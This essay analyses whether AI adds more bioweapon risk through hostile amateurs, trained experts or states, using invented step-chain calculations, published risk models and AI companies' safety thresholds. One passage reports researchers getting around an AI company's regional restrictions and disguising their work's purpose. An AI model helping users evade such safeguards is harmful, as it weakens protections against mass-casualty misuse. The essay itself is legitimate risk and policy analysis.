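A state laboratory is more like a normal workplace than a lone amateur's setup is. Its staff have colleagues, equipment and feedback from their own tests, and the state may run its own AI model. Findings about professionals may therefore apply better to state teams than findings about novices do to lone amateurs. But a determined attacker may try harder than a volunteer in a trial.

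The answer also depends on the type of attack. Sending scam emails is similar to customer support, because the attacker writes many similar short messages and soon learns which ones work. The large gains among weak support workers are therefore probably a reasonable guide to how much AI helps unskilled scammers. Biological weapons are too different for that comparison to be useful, since one failed step can ruin months of work. The Active Site laboratory trial, in which AI did not clearly help more novices finish, is a closer comparison.

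Employers also care mostly about average performance, while the risk of catastrophe depends on the few people who succeed. An AI model that helped only one of 300 hostile amateurs would look useless in most trials.

### Are there more hostile amateurs or hostile experts?

A simple way to compare the groups is to multiply three numbers:

added harm = number of hostile people × added chance of success × damage per success

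The added chance of success means the absolute rather than relative increase, because someone whose chance rises from one in a billion to one in a million will still almost certainly fail.

The main argument for worrying about amateurs is that there are far more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. Hostile amateurs would outnumber hostile experts by 1,500 to 1, so they could carry out more successful attacks even if each amateur were much less likely to succeed.

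One reply from those who worry more about experts is that experts gain first. AI can probably help a trained person past the one or two steps holding them back before it can guide a beginner through a whole project. If governments and companies wait until novices succeed in trials, they may act too late.

The other reply is that past attackers had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. The main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was a senior American biodefence researcher.

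This history is weak evidence about who would attack with AI's help. Scientists quoted in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, knew of only one large-scale misuse of biological research, the anthrax letters. We can't infer from one or two cases how common hostility is among scientists. Amateurs also had little chance of making a biological weapon before AI, so many of those who wanted to may never have tried.

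Recent cases also involve trained people. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, all five biological case studies that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved researchers who had got around the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. But The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic was unsure of their aims, and research of this kind can be legitimate.

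The cases may also leave out amateurs who gave up early. They provide little evidence about the most capable AI, because only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) involved the company's Fable or Mythos models.

### How the number of steps changes the answer

The earlier model of a chain of steps can test the argument about numbers. Suppose, as before, that AI raises an amateur's chance of success at each step from 50% to 70% and an expert's from 95% to 98%. Suppose also that everyone tries once and that the steps are independent.

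AI raises an amateur's chance of finishing a ten-step project from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 300 hostile amateurs, that adds about 8.2 expected successes. AI raises an expert's chance from 60% to 82%, but with only 0.2 hostile experts, that adds 0.04 expected successes.

| Steps in the project | Successes AI adds among amateurs | Successes AI adds among experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
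| 30 | 0.007 | 0.07 |

In this example, AI adds more successes among experts than among amateurs once the project has 24 or more steps. The numbers are invented and don't forecast attacks. But an amateur's chance of finishing shrinks so quickly as steps are added that helping hostile amateurs may add less risk than helping experts, even if there are many more amateurs.

The same model supports the view that experts can be the bigger concern at first and amateurs later, as AI improves. Suppose a better AI raises the chance of success at each step to 90% for amateurs and 99% for experts. On a 30-step project, it would add about 13 successes among amateurs and 0.1 among experts, compared with no AI. It would now add more successes among experts only if the project had at least 78 steps.

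Trials can also reveal added risk more clearly when the participants are experts. If 100 novices attempted the ten-step project without AI and another 100 used the original AI, we would expect about zero and three successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the same numbers of experts, we would expect about 60 and 82. A trial could therefore easily miss the novices' gain, even though in this example it adds nearly 200 times as many successes overall as the experts' gain.

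### Changing the other assumptions

Experts may be more or less likely than amateurs to attack. They have more to lose, but they also know that they might succeed. Their attacks may also do more damage, for example if they can build a more dangerous weapon. But if a disease spreads easily, the damage may depend little on who released it.

| Assumption | AI adds more harm through experts from |
|---|---|
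| Same hostility rate and damage | 24 steps |
| Experts are 10 times as likely to be hostile | 18 steps |
| Experts' attacks do 100 times the damage | 12 steps |
| Both differences | 7 steps |

Teamwork can also make a big difference. Suppose two amateurs work together, and each step succeeds if either of them manages it. AI then raises their chance at each step from 75% to 91%. On a 20-step project, AI adds about 0.3 expected successes for two such pairs, more than it adds for 300 amateurs working alone.

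But this assumes the partners fail independently. Two beginners who believe the same wrong answer from the same AI gain nothing from each other, and looking for a partner increases the risk of getting caught. State teams already combine many specialists, so using AI to fill knowledge gaps may help them less than it would help a scientist working alone.

Amateurs also differ in skill. Suppose three of the 300 have taught themselves enough to manage each step 80% of the time alone and 90% with AI. On a 20-step project, AI adds about 0.33 expected successes among these three and 0.24 among the other 297 combined. The typical amateur may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from amateurs as a group.

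### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a more general version of this problem, in which many actors have little power and a few have a lot. An actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. It stays close to zero at low power, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty.

One analysis finds that if a biological attack or accident happened, a powerful person or group would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If causing one takes fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

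An AI agent that reliably carries out some of the steps effectively shortens the chain. In the invented example, 300 amateurs with AI have about 0.24 expected successes on a 20-step project. If a new agent did ten of those steps perfectly, this would rise to about 8.5. Experts would gain too, but their chance of finishing was already 67%, so it could not double.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits what actors can achieve. If each amateur has a 1% chance of passing one of the ten steps and AI doesn't help with that step, AI adds only about 0.1 successes among the 300 amateurs, compared with 8.2 when it helps with every step.

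Montague (2023) describes Sandberg and Nelson's conclusion differently, saying they found that students and hobbyists as a group pose most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's abstract supports this only when there are few steps. But Montague also notes their warning that one much harder step could change which actors pose the greatest threat. Whether AI helps with the hardest step may therefore matter more than how much it helps on average.

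### The people in between

The best attempt to put real estimates into this kind of calculation suggests that AI could add the most risk through people with some scientific training. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic, combining historical cases, interviews and forecasts with data on how many people have different levels of training.

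Righetti imagines a future AI that lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) complete the laboratory work and also helps them plan an attack. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from his central estimates.

| Group | Number of people | Able to do the laboratory work, before and after AI | Would try each year, per million able | Share of the added risk |
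|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% to 40% | 0.3 | About 10% |
| People with STEM bachelor's degrees | 20 million | 1% to 11% | 0.03 to 0.06 | About 70% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01 to 0.02 | About 20% |

Without AI, the PhDs account for about 70% of the risk. AI also raises their success rate in the laboratory by more percentage points than anyone else's. But the STEM graduates account for most of the added risk, because there are more than 100 times as many of them as PhDs. AI can therefore widen the gap between experts and less skilled people even when most of the added risk comes from the less skilled.

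In this scenario, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work typically gave somewhat lower estimates, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

All of these estimates are very uncertain. Righetti puts the annual chance with AI between 0.15% and 13%, and the hostility of biology PhDs between 0.03 and 3 per million. At 3 per million, PhDs would add more risk than everyone else combined.

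He also assumes that hostility doubles among the two less trained groups, because more people would try if they thought AI could help them succeed. Without that increase, the STEM graduates' share of the added risk would fall to about 60%, still the largest of any group.

The AI in the scenario is hypothetical, and Active Site's trial of novices found no increase of that size on its core tasks. Righetti also leaves out states and uses the same damage estimate for all three groups. His model is therefore useful for comparing lone attackers who have different levels of training, but not for comparing them with a state weapons programme.

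### How many people could cause a catastrophe?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what happens if mass destruction becomes easy. He hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing or international cooperation. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

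Bostrom's argument about amateurs starts from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million belongs to this group and 1,000 people can make a devastating weapon, there is a 0.1% chance that any of them would want to use it. If 100 million people can make it, about 100 of them would want to use it.

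The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities might survive, because few groups would build one and each bomb would do limited damage. But if the same team could make a disease that kills billions, one success would be catastrophic. So AI that helped only a few amateurs complete a project could be disastrous in one field and tolerable in another.

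Bostrom also describes a danger from powerful actors that doesn't depend on how many people can attack. In his example, a new technology makes it easy to track nuclear-armed submarines. A state could then hope to destroy its enemy's weapons in a first strike, so both sides would have a reason to attack first. AI could increase this danger without giving amateurs any new abilities.

The two dangers call for different responses. Bostrom discusses countering amateurs with surveillance, licences, background checks and limits on who can buy certain laboratory equipment. These measures would do little against states, so he looks to international cooperation to change states' incentives.

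Bostrom doesn't claim that the world is definitely vulnerable. A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means. In 2026, lone hackers or small groups used AI to attack dozens of organisations. These cases are early evidence of such a trend in cybercrime, but they involved data theft and spying, so they provide little evidence about mass killing.

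### Can a state do harm without meaning to?

Counting hostile people is a poor way to estimate the risk from states, because a weapons programme can cause a disaster that nobody intended. The blog post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. The Soviet Union developed contagious weapons even though states have good reason not to use a contagious weapon that could kill their own people.

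If AI let a state run twice as many dangerous projects with the same accident rate per project, the expected number of accidents would double, even if the state never planned an attack. AI might also make each project safer, for example by spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the expected number of accidents could rise or fall overall.

The post still concludes that most of the risk of a biological catastrophe comes from terrorists and other non-state groups, because many would be motivated to attack if they had the technology. It recommends making it harder for people with few resources to obtain weapons, through measures such as screening DNA orders and strengthening safeguards on AI models. But it describes its estimates as highly uncertain and based partly on intuition.

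### Where AI companies draw the line

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The table compares the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025 version).

| | Less capable users | More capable users |
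|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a STEM degree, make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | The model lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists |
| OpenAI | The model meaningfully helps people with a basic relevant technical background create a known threat | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
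| Google DeepMind | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | No separate biological threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI set their lower thresholds at people much like the STEM graduates in Righetti's model, while Google DeepMind classifies actors by their resources. None of the three sets its lower threshold at complete beginners.

Anthropic justified its lower threshold in an earlier version of its policy, which warned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect better defences to make up for it.

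Anthropic has changed which actors its upper threshold covers. According to Anthropic (2026), in March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. The current policy instead describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and the weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Another Anthropic threshold covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in areas such as weapons development. At that level, the company recommends that developers guard against users backed by the most powerful states. It currently tests this threshold only for research on AI itself.

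OpenAI's two levels also trigger different safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* applies the lower level to models that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and the upper level to models that could create new routes. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the lower level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For models at the upper level, it also requires safeguards during development.

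### What the thresholds could miss

A threshold based on novices can miss much larger gains among experts, like those in the ten-step example. A company that tested only novices might conclude that the model was safe to release without extra safeguards.

The upper thresholds only partly fill this gap, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's mainly concern new weapons. A lone scientist who needs help with one step of making a known weapon is too skilled for the lower threshold and isn't making the kind of weapon the upper one mainly concerns. Google DeepMind's threshold could cover this scientist, since someone with a PhD may have little money or equipment. But it could miss a wealthy group that has no scientists and relies on AI instead.

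Safeguards make the gap between amateurs and experts matter less, because they restrict most users whatever their training. Anthropic blocks some biology requests but lets trusted users apply for exemptions. A hostile expert with a real job in biology would have a much better chance of getting one than an amateur.

The thresholds are also vague about how many people an AI model would have to help. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's lower threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. With 300 hostile novices, the first reading would mean 0.03 expected successes and the second 300. Righetti's scenario avoids this problem by specifying a rise of 10 percentage points in a randomized controlled trial.

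The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's lower threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and the suggested baseline for Anthropic's upper threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each of ten new models raised the success rate by 2 percentage points over the last, each increase might look harmless, but the total would be 20 points.

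OpenAI defines its lower threshold for cyberattacks without reference to the user's skill. A model crosses it by removing the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. This covers both a beginner who gains a new ability and a state that expands its operations. It also fits Anthropic's finding that the ability to organise AI agents now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. But governments couldn't tell from a model crossing the threshold whether to prepare for more attackers or for more attacks by existing ones.

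Safeguards on a company's own products do little against a state that builds its own AI or steals the company's model. For its upper biological threshold, Anthropic therefore recommends that developers protect their models against theft by well-resourced attackers. It doesn't unconditionally promise to do this itself. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest safeguards would determine the pace of AI development.
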